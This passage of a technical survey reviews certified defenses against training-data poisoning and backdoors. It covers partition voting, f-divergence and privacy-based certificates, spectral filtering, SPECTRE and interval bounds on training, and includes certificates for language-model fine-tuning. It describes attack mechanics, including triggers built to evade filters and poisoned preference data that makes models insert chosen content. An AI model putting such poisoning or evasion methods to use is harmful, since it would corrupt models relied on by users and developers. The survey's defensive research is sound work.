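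The earlier two-dimensional backdoor example has this problem because its clean data don't constrain the weight b. If clean training happened to end at b = 1, the model would misclassify the triggered input (−1, 2) without any poison. Wang and Feizi explicitly assume that the trigger does not work on a cleanly trained model when they describe DPA as a defense against backdoors.

Certified accuracy on ordinary test images does not measure how many triggered inputs would receive a certificate. Separately trained models may disagree about an input unlike anything in their training data, and when the vote is close, the certificate covers only a small number of poisoned training examples.

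The developer wants A(S′)(x + τ) = A(S)(x), so that the trigger makes no difference even after poisoning. To certify this, the developer must also assume a limit on how far the attacker can change the test input.

### Limiting the number and size of changes together

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, separately limit how many training examples the attacker can alter, how much each one's input can change, how much its label can change, and how much the test input can change. The attacker may not add or delete training examples.

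The method combines bagging with noise. It draws a random sample of the training examples, adds noise to their inputs and, if needed, to their labels, trains a model on them, and records the model's prediction on a noisy copy of the test input. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority vote.

The proof compares the distribution of noisy samples that the method would draw from clean data with the distribution it would draw from poisoned data. It measures how far apart they are with an f-divergence, which takes the ratio of the two probabilities at each outcome, applies a convex function f that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averages the results. If the divergence is small, the method would draw nearly the same samples with or without the poison, so the vote shares cannot differ much. This holds whatever the model does with each sample, so the proof works for any training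 algorithm.

Total variation is the simplest f-divergence to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. If it is at most v, each label's vote share changes by at most v, so the winning label cannot change if it leads by more than 2v.

For example, suppose the attacker alters 300 of 60,000 images and each model trains on a sample of 100. A sample contains no poisoned images with probability 61%, one with probability 30%, and more than one with probability 9%. Without noise, v is 39%, the chance that a sample contains any poison, so the winner needs a lead of 79 percentage points. If the attacker moves each altered image by a distance of at most 1 and the noise has σ = 0.5, a sample with s poisoned images adds only a fraction 2Φ(√s) − 1 of its probability to v. That fraction is 68% for one poisoned image and 84% for two. This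 lowers v to 28% and the required lead to 57 points.

If the attacker can also move the test image by 1, √s becomes √(s + 1) and v rises to 75%, at which point no lead is large enough to certify the prediction. Rose and Oprea therefore use a sharper family, the hockey-stick divergences, which give the best certificates the vote shares allow if computed exactly. Protection against a change at test time still requires more noise or a clearer vote.

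The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. One backdoor test used only the digits 1 and 7 and allowed changes of length at most 1 to both training and test images. RAB's certified accuracy fell to zero once the attacker altered more than 0.5% of the training images. The new method still certified more than 45% of test images when 2% of the training images, about 260, were altered. RAB trains every model on all the poisoned images, so its noise has to grow with the square root of their number. The new method trains each model on a small random sample, which contains only a few poisoned images.

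The advantage depends on each change being small. On MNIST, when each altered training image could move by a Euclidean distance of 2 instead of 1, the certificates were hardly better than those from bagging alone. Adding a white patch of four by four pixels to a black background moves an image by 4, which exceeds both limits. Label noise was even harder to use, because each example has only one label to learn from. It improved on bagging alone only in tasks with two classes, where the certificates for the digits 1 and 7 reached 3.5% of the training set.

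### Privacy as a limit on influence

A differentially private training algorithm is random, and changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^θ. (Privacy researchers usually write ε for θ.) Changing k examples one at a time applies this bound k times, so the probability changes by at most a factor of e^(kθ).

This gives a certificate directly. If a label wins a share p_A of repeated training runs, it wins at least e^(−kθ)p_A after k changes, while a runner-up with share p_B gets at most e^(kθ)p_B. The prediction is safe if

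k < ln(p_A/p_B)/(2θ).

With vote shares of 80% and 10%, the budget is 20 examples for θ = 0.05 but only one for θ = 1. These shares are taken over many training runs, each with fresh randomness. A single privately trained model comes from only one such run, so it has no certificate of its own.

Most practical algorithms satisfy a weaker definition, which also permits a small additive change δ in each probability. This allowance grows quickly over k steps, so the simple argument gives small budgets. In *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), Liu, Cullen and colleagues improved the calculation for training that clips each gradient and adds noise, the method that Hong and colleagues tested with weaker settings. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues object that this calculation ignores what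 happens when several poisoned examples land in the same batch. Together, they can move the gradient sum by several times the clipping length, so some of the 2023 budgets may be too large.

Saxena and colleagues instead compute a privacy profile, which gives the smallest δ for each θ. The profile is a set of hockey-stick divergences, so it measures the same kind of difference as Rose and Oprea's method. Saxena and colleagues treat each combination of additions and removals separately because this gives tighter certificates than a single bound for all combinations.

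The result has a simple approximation when there is plenty of noise. Let each training example enter a batch with probability γ, and let the noise have σ times the clipping length. Saxena and colleagues observe that one step then resembles adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/γ. Over T steps, the poison's total effect relative to the noise grows with √T, and the certificate takes the same form as RAB's:

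k < (σ/(2γ√T))(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With γ = 1%, σ = 5, 800 steps and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the budget is 22 examples, or 0.04% of a training set of 60,000. More noise or fewer steps would raise the budget but usually lower accuracy.

Saxena and colleagues also use privacy theory's rules for combining several sources of randomness to cover changes to the training data and the test input together. One combination adds Gaussian noise to the test input of a DPA vote. Suppose one label gets 90% of the votes from 100 models, averaged over the noise, and the attacker inserts ten training examples and moves the test input by half the noise's standard deviation.

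1. In the worst case, the ten poisoned models all voted for the winning label before the attack.
2. The label then has 80 votes among the other 90 models, or 88.9%.
3. The change to the test input lowers this to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.889) − 0.5), or 76%.
4. That is still 69% of all 100 votes, so the prediction cannot change.

Saxena and colleagues obtained joint certificates of this kind on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both DPA and private training. Private training requires many runs to estimate the vote shares. Certifying a budget of R additions or removals requires checking R + 1 cases.

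### How many labels hold a prediction in place?

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) measures how fragile a dataset is instead of changing how models train on it. For a given test input, the measure is the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives that input the attacker's label. This equals the fewest errors a linear classifier can make on the original training labels while giving the input the attacker's label. Balcan and colleagues use the same count in their correctness certificates.

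Gupta and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They therefore compute a range.

- For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, find the smallest number of errors in each and add the results. No classifier can do better on the whole dataset than the best possible result on every part.
- For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count its errors on the original data.

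In a dataset of 1,404 handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough for some linear classifier to misclassify a particular 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound on the number of label changes needed to flip a prediction ranged from about 1% of the training labels to just under a third. The lower bounds were much weaker, averaging less than one label on 11 of the datasets. On census data with 80,136 training examples, the average lower bound was 87 labels and the average upper bound was 2,542.

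These numbers do not certify an ordinary trained model. A support vector machine minimises hinge loss rather than the number of errors, so a few wrong labels on inputs far from the boundary can move the boundary a long way. Reaching the upper bound also does not ensure a successful attack. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels they had found and retrained, the test input received the attacker's label in almost every case on tweets but in only 17% of cases on the handwritten digits.

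### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts DPA to this setting. The method splits the fine-tuning data, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every token, with all of them continuing from the winner. If the attacker cannot change the first token, every unpoisoned model receives the same text before voting on the second as it would without the attack, and so on. The budget for a passage is therefore the smallest budget at any of its tokens.

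Many changes to a reply are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output. Validity can hold against an attacker who controls many more models. Suppose an assistant is choosing where to send a package, and 100 models cast 50 votes for "Boston", 40 for "Austin" and 10 for "Moscow", where "Moscow" is the harmful output. An attacker who controls six models can break stability by making "Austin" win. To make "Moscow" win, the attacker must take votes from both leading cities. With 23 models, the attacker can get at most 33 votes for "Moscow", which leaves 34 for "Boston" and 33 for "Austin" at best, so the attack needs 24.

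The largest test split 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools into 500 parts of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a billion-parameter language model on each part. The models' vote was for the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, the certified radius was 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models.

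Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Parallel hardware could remove most of the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made predictions about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

Free text proved harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models on human preferences between replies, with the data split into 20 parts. Even with run-off voting, the stable part of a reply averaged about eight tokens when one training example was changed and about one token when nine were. For validity, they tested for how many tokens they could guarantee that an attacker couldn't make the model continue a specified unsafe reply. This certified length averaged 20 to 25 tokens for one changed example and 8 to 9 for nine.

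A collective certificate raised the last figure to at least 21 tokens. It assumes that the attacker must spread one budget over many prompts, such as successive turns of a conversation. An attacker who cares about only one reply can use the whole budget on it, so the individual certificate is the relevant one for a targeted attack.

The vote again helped against more poisoning than it was certified to withstand. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models insert content about chosen companies, people or topics. Where the attack worked best against a single model, splitting the data cut its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

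A trigger in the prompt raises the same difficulty as a trigger in an image. The certificate can show that poisoning did not change the reply to that prompt, but not that the prompt is harmless. The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data. Every model in the vote starts from the same pretrained network, so poison in the pretraining text can affect all of them. To certify a reply against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, a developer relying on DPA would have to pretrain at least 500 language models, each on about 0.2% of the text.

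## Can gradient filtering be made to protect individual predictions?

Sever's guarantee already protects individual predictions in some simple models. This requires the average clean loss to curve upward in every direction, so that a limit on the loss also limits how far the parameters can be from the clean optimum.

### From average loss to a safe margin

Suppose the average clean loss F is ξ-strongly convex and the base learner converges fully. Let w be the parameters that Sever returns and w* the clean optimum.

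1. Strong convexity gives F(w) − F(w*) ≥ (ξ/2)‖w − w*‖².
2. By the corollary that Diakonikolas and colleagues proved, F(w) − F(w*) is at most a constant times εσ²/ξ.
3. Together, these give ‖w − w*‖ ≤ Cσ√ε/ξ for some constant C.
4. In a linear model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |w·x − w*·x| ≤ (Cσ√ε/ξ)‖x‖.

The margin of a prediction is |w·x|, the distance of the output from zero. If the margin exceeds the right-hand side of step 4, the clean optimum gives x the same label.

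With C = 1, σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and ξ = 0.5, the parameters lie within 0.2 of the clean optimum. If the output on an input of length 1 is 0.3, the clean optimum's output is at least 0.1, so the label is the same. If the output is 0.1, the clean optimum's output could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so its label could be different.

The bound on the parameters covers all inputs at once, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing the poison after seeing x. But Sever's theorem holds only with probability 9/10, so an attack on a safe input might still work in one training run out of ten. If the developer ran Sever five times with fresh random cutoffs and took a majority vote, the chance of a successful attack would fall below 1%.

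Sever's actual threshold of 12σ² is less favourable. At 1% contamination, it allows the average gradient to shift by about 0.33σ, which moves the parameters by 0.66 when ξ = 0.5, so neither input would be safe. Long inputs also need large margins. With 10,000 features of variance 1, a typical input has length 100, so even a parameter distance of 0.2 requires a margin of 20, but typical outputs are only about as large as the length of w*.

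For linear regression with independent noise and well-behaved inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the parameter distance directly, at order √ε. Their proof requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, which is a billion for ten features and 1% contamination, ignoring constants.

Raising the penalty on large parameters increases ξ, but this stops making more inputs safe once the penalty dominates the loss. Beyond that point, w* shrinks in proportion to 1/ξ, so the margins shrink as fast as the parameter distance.

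### Triggers, flat directions and several minima

A trigger makes the input longer, so the prediction needs a larger margin to stay protected. Suppose the clean optimum outputs 0.3 with or without the trigger. At a parameter distance of 0.2 from that optimum, the label is guaranteed only if the triggered input is shorter than 1.5. If the original input has length 1 and the trigger is perpendicular to it, a trigger longer than about 1.1 removes the guarantee.

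Along a flat direction, ξ is zero and the parameter distance has no limit. A slight curvature helps little, since ξ = 0.005 gives a distance of 20 instead of 0.2. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens in federated learning. Honest devices have small gradients along flat directions, so a hostile device can determine the direction of the update with a small gradient. If nine honest devices have gradients of at most 0.01 along some parameter, a tenth device needs a gradient of only 0.09. It can imitate the honest devices in the other directions.

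Their defense checks the sign of each device's gradient for each parameter. If too few devices agree on the sign, the server leaves that parameter unchanged. Otherwise, it averages the gradients after dropping the extreme values. Across their datasets of emails, photographs and tweets, this lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks by 61.6% on average and accuracy by 1.2%. The defense also discards updates that help only a few honest devices, so the model may again perform worse on rare kinds of data.

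When the loss is not convex, a small gradient does not show which minimum the model has reached. For example, the average loss (w² − 1)² has minima at w = 1 and w = −1. The loss and its gradient are zero at both, so a guarantee on the loss or the gradient holds at both, but the output wx has opposite signs at the two minima. An attacker who can influence which minimum training reaches can choose the prediction.

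### Filtering within groups

A developer who worries about one kind of input could divide the training data into groups, filter each group's gradients separately, and seek a guarantee for each group's average. This can make the filter more sensitive. Suppose two equally large groups have average gradients of +3 and −3 along some direction, with variance 1 inside each group. The pooled variance along that direction is 10, so at the same contamination fraction, a filter on all the data must tolerate a shift about three times as large as a filter on one group must.

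But the attacker can put all the poison in one group. If the poison equals 1% of the clean data and the group holds 2% of the clean data, a third of the group's examples are poisoned. Sever's proof then fails because it allows the number of poisoned examples kept plus clean examples removed to reach ten times the original poison, which is more than three times the size of the group. In a group that holds 1% of the clean data, half of the examples would be poisoned, and a filter without other information could not tell which half was clean.

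Each group must hold at least 19% of the clean data for its contamination to stay at or below 5%, so there can be at most five groups. Protecting a single rare input would require a group so small that the attacker could easily outnumber its clean examples. The developer must also define the groups in advance, and triggered inputs may not belong to any of them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues used a coarse version of this method in their classification tests, where they filtered spam and legitimate mail separately, which improved performance. They also removed a larger fraction of examples than the overall contamination fraction, because the attacker might plant all the poison in the smaller class. If the smaller class makes up a fifth of the data and the contamination fraction is 1%, their rule removes about 5% of each class. If the data were split into fifty groups of 2% each, a fixed rule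 would have to remove a third of every group, even if 49 of them contained no poison.

### Filtering what the network has learned

Once a network fits all its training examples, gradients are little help in telling poisoned examples from clean ones. The network's internal features can still differ between the two, because the network relies on the trigger to give triggered images the attacker's label. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the spectral signatures defense, which uses this difference.

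1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, score the examples that carry it as Sever does, with features in place of gradients.
3. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones.
4. Train a new network on the rest.

The contamination fraction is now the poisoned share of one class, so 250 poisoned images are 5% of a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 but 0.5% of the whole training set.

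Tran and colleagues prove that the defense can separate clean from poisoned examples if their average features are far enough apart. Suppose the features of each group have variance at most σ² in any direction, and the squared distance between the averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Then there is a score cutoff with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones below it. This requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart at 5% contamination and 24 at 1%. The theorem does not cover poison closer than that, and it allows some poison to remain even when the condition holds.

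In Tran and colleagues' 16 main tests on CIFAR-10, the defense left at most 57 of 250 poisoned images, and usually fewer than ten. After retraining, every backdoor's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poison. The same scores computed on raw pixels did not work. Tran and colleagues also tried existing methods for robust stochastic optimisation, among which they cite Sever, and report that these could not reliably detect the poisoned images, but give no numbers.

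*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found the defense less reliable. It tested a one-pixel trigger and a version designed to evade the defense, in which each poisoned training image carries one of three pixels and the attacker adds all three at test time. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
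| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral filter made the attack stronger because it removed clean images and kept the poison. Like Sever, it can miss poison that lies along a direction of low variance. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 6 along the second axis. The variance is then 100 along the first axis and 2.7 along the second, so the filter scores examples along the first axis, where the poison looks normal.

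SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues' defense, first rescales the features so that clean data vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 and 2.7, so the poison's direction stands out. To rescale the features, SPECTRE must estimate the clean covariance from contaminated data, so it uses a robust estimator. It then scores examples along several directions at once, giving the most weight to the directions with the largest variance.

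The theory behind the estimator assumes Gaussian features and on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of contaminated data. Hayase and colleagues reduced the 4,096 features to at most about 100 dimensions, but they had only 5,000 examples per class, and even 50 dimensions with 5% contamination would require a million, ignoring logarithmic factors. The choice of dimension also matters. With 20 dimensions, SPECTRE removed none of the poison in its worst case, and with 100 it removed 4%. A rule that picks the dimension automatically raised the worst case to 87%.

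The experimental results are therefore much better than the theory can explain. The tests used attacks designed to evade the older filter, and SPECTRE received the number of poisoned images as an input. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that SPECTRE fails against stronger attacks with more poisoned images.

### When a little poison remains

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) proved a guarantee for a filter of this type in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They assume that clean and poisoned features are both Gaussian and that the poisoned ones vary less. If the averages of the two groups are far enough apart, the filter reduces the contamination fraction from α to a constant times αᵐ, where a larger m requires a larger separation. With m = 3 and a constant of 1, 10% becomes 0.1%. After rescaling,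 the required separation grows like √log(1/α), far more slowly than the 1/√ε in Tran and colleagues' theorem.

A smaller share of poison may still be enough for a backdoor, especially if training is long. Wang, Hayase and colleagues trained a federated model on images of handwriting for 1,200 rounds, with 15% of the devices hostile. The backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time when SPECTRE filtered gradients and 99.0% when it filtered features. The filters let a little poison through in each round, and its effect built up.

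They therefore combined filtering with early stopping. A second model trains from scratch on the filtered updates and stops as soon as its training accuracy levels off. At test time, it takes over whenever the main model predicts the attacker's target label. Early stopping works because a network learns a backdoor more slowly than its main task when contamination is low, and filtering keeps contamination low enough for this to help. At 3% contamination, the main task reached 99% accuracy while the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time, but at 25% the network learned the backdoor first.

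The combination cut backdoor success to 0.7% with 15% hostile devices and held it to 5.0% with 45%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the backdoor success rate was 18.7% with 45% hostile devices.

The theory for the second model concerns individual predictions. If the remaining contamination is at most 1/(4(L − 1)), where L is the number of classes, an early-stopped network gives a test input its correct label with high probability, with or without the trigger. For ten classes, the limit is 2.8%. However, the result assumes a very wide two-layer network and data that fall into clusters. It predicts that training will succeed if these assumptions hold, but a developer cannot use it to check a particular prediction from a trained model.

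### Putting the trigger into the loss

Adversarial training, in which the learner minimises the loss under the worst permitted trigger, removes the flat directions that triggers exploit.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the second coordinate is zero on clean inputs, and the attacker adds copies of (−1, 2) with the label +1. Suppose the permitted triggers can change the second coordinate by up to 2 in either direction, and the weights are (1, b).

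- On a clean example, the worst trigger lowers the margin by 2|b|, so the clean loss is no longer flat in b.
- On a poisoned example, the output is −1 + 2b before the learner applies a trigger. If b is positive, the worst trigger subtracts 2b and leaves −1.

Raising b therefore no longer helps the model fit the poison and can worsen its fit to clean data, so learning the backdoor does not lower the training loss.

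A developer could also use Sever to minimize this worst-case loss, which is convex for a linear model because it is a maximum of convex functions. If the gradients satisfied the theorem's conditions, the corollary would bound the average worst-case loss on clean inputs, and so cover triggered inputs too. The bound would still be on an average over inputs, so an attacker could target a single input.

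Manoj and Blum proved that filtering and backdoor-robust learning are nearly equivalent, but the conditions differ in each direction. In one direction, if a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and some classifier has a low worst-case error on the filtered set, then minimising that error on the filtered set gives a classifier that resists triggers on new data. The proof allows up to a third of the original training set to be poisoned.

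Conversely, a learner that tolerates a contamination fraction of 2α yields a filter for a fraction α, if α is at most one sixth. The factor of two can come from splitting the data. If 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, are split into two halves, one half may contain all 100, which is 2% of that half. The filter trains a robust classifier on each half and removes the examples in the other half whose labels disagree with its predictions. The poisoned examples have wrong labels, so a classifier that ignores triggers will disagree with nearly all of them. If it errs on 1% of inputs, it will also remove about 50 clean examples from each half.

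Under the equivalence, a filter must remove enough poison for adversarial training to succeed, whereas Sever's theorem allows a filter to keep any poison that barely moves the average gradient. Efficient algorithms for adversarial training exist for linear classifiers with some simple families of additive triggers, but Manoj and Blum left open how well the approach detects backdoors in deep networks.

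### Bounding every model that training could reach

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) certify individual predictions more directly in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, follows ordinary gradient descent and records, for each parameter, an interval containing every value the attacker could have caused.

1. Before training, each interval contains only the parameter's starting value.
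2. For each example in a batch, the method bounds the gradient over all parameter settings within the current intervals. This accounts for poison in earlier batches.
3. It also bounds how much further the gradient could move if the attacker changed that example.
4. For each parameter, it adds up the bounds from step 2 and the n largest extra changes from step 3, where n is the number of poisoned examples allowed per batch.
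5. It widens the intervals accordingly and moves to the next batch.

To certify a prediction, the method bounds the network's outputs over all the final intervals. If the lowest possible output for the predicted class exceeds the highest possible output for every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

The method leaves training unchanged if the attacker can alter examples only by a limited amount. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer must clip the gradients, because otherwise a single example could move the parameters without limit.

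The intervals can grow much faster than the attacker's actual influence. In the earlier model with one parameter w and the loss ½(w − x)², if the clean examples average 1, each batch holds 100 examples, and the attacker moves one example per batch by up to 10, the poison can shift the average gradient by 0.1 either way. With a step size of 0.1, the range of values that w can actually reach is never wider than 0.2. But the method combines the highest value of w with the gradient at the lowest value, and vice versa, so the interval widens by a tenth at every step, plus the effect of the new poison.

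| Steps | Width the attacker can cause | Width of the computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23 |

Sosnin and colleagues found that useful certificates often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds loosen as networks get wider or deeper and are weaker for problems with many classes. They are also loose because the n worst examples for one parameter are unlikely to be the worst for all the others.

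The experiments used small networks or retrained only the last layers of larger ones.

| Task | What the researchers trained | Attack considered |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | Networks with about 50 units per layer | Small changes to up to all 10,000 examples in a batch |
| Handwritten digits | A classifier on 32 features | Wrong labels only |
| Retinal scans, normal or abnormal | The 100-unit dense layer of a small network | Up to 600 poisoned examples in a batch of 6,000 |
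| Steering angles for a car | The dense layers of a driving network | Small changes to the angles, for example in 300 training images |

On the retinal scans, one rare disease was new to the network, and the attacker could poison only images of that disease. When the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 images per batch were mislabelled. Certificates against backdoors were much weaker. Even without any poison, a trigger that could change each pixel by 0.009 reduced the certified accuracy on triggered images below 50%.

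These budgets apply to each batch. A developer who expects 100 poisoned examples in the whole dataset must set n to 100 if they could all appear in one batch, and the method then allows for 100 in every batch.

On handwritten digits, Abstract Gradient Training never certified more than DPA, the splitting and voting method, but it needed far less computation. It typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training, whereas the version of DPA in the comparison trained 3,000 models.

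### From the error of a mean to the change in one output

A gradient filter limits the error in the mean gradient, but a pointwise certificate must limit how far any permitted training set can move the output at x. To derive the certificate from the filter's guarantee, a proof must bound how much a given gradient error can change the parameters, and then how much that change can move the output. For linear models, strong convexity gives the first bound and the length of x gives the second, but no comparable bounds hold for deep networks in general.

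Another obstacle is that one poisoned example can change the direction along which the filter scores all the others, and therefore which clean examples it removes. Sever's proof allows up to ten removed clean examples for each poisoned one. Suppose a developer filters the whole dataset and then trains with DPA, and the vote on some input withstands 24 insertions or deletions. If each poisoned example can also cause the removal of ten clean ones, it accounts for 11 of those changes, so the certificate covers only two poisoned examples. A useful certificate would need a filter whose output changes little when one example changes, which Sever's theorem does not guarantee.

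A developer can avoid this problem by splitting the data first and filtering within each part. The filter must be deterministic, with any random cutoffs fixed in advance. Each poisoned example then affects at most one vote, and DPA's certificate holds. Filtering may improve the votes of models trained on contaminated parts, and so help against attacks beyond the certified budget. But the certificate does not depend on the filter's theorem, and would be equally valid with any other deterministic training method.

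None of the methods listed in Rose and Oprea's 2026 overview of certified defenses derives a pointwise certificate from gradient filtering. The overview groups existing methods into randomized smoothing, voting, differential privacy and certificates for particular learning algorithms. Abstract Gradient Training belongs to the last group, as do certificates from 2025 and 2026 for graph neural networks and support vector machines, which use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as a linear model.
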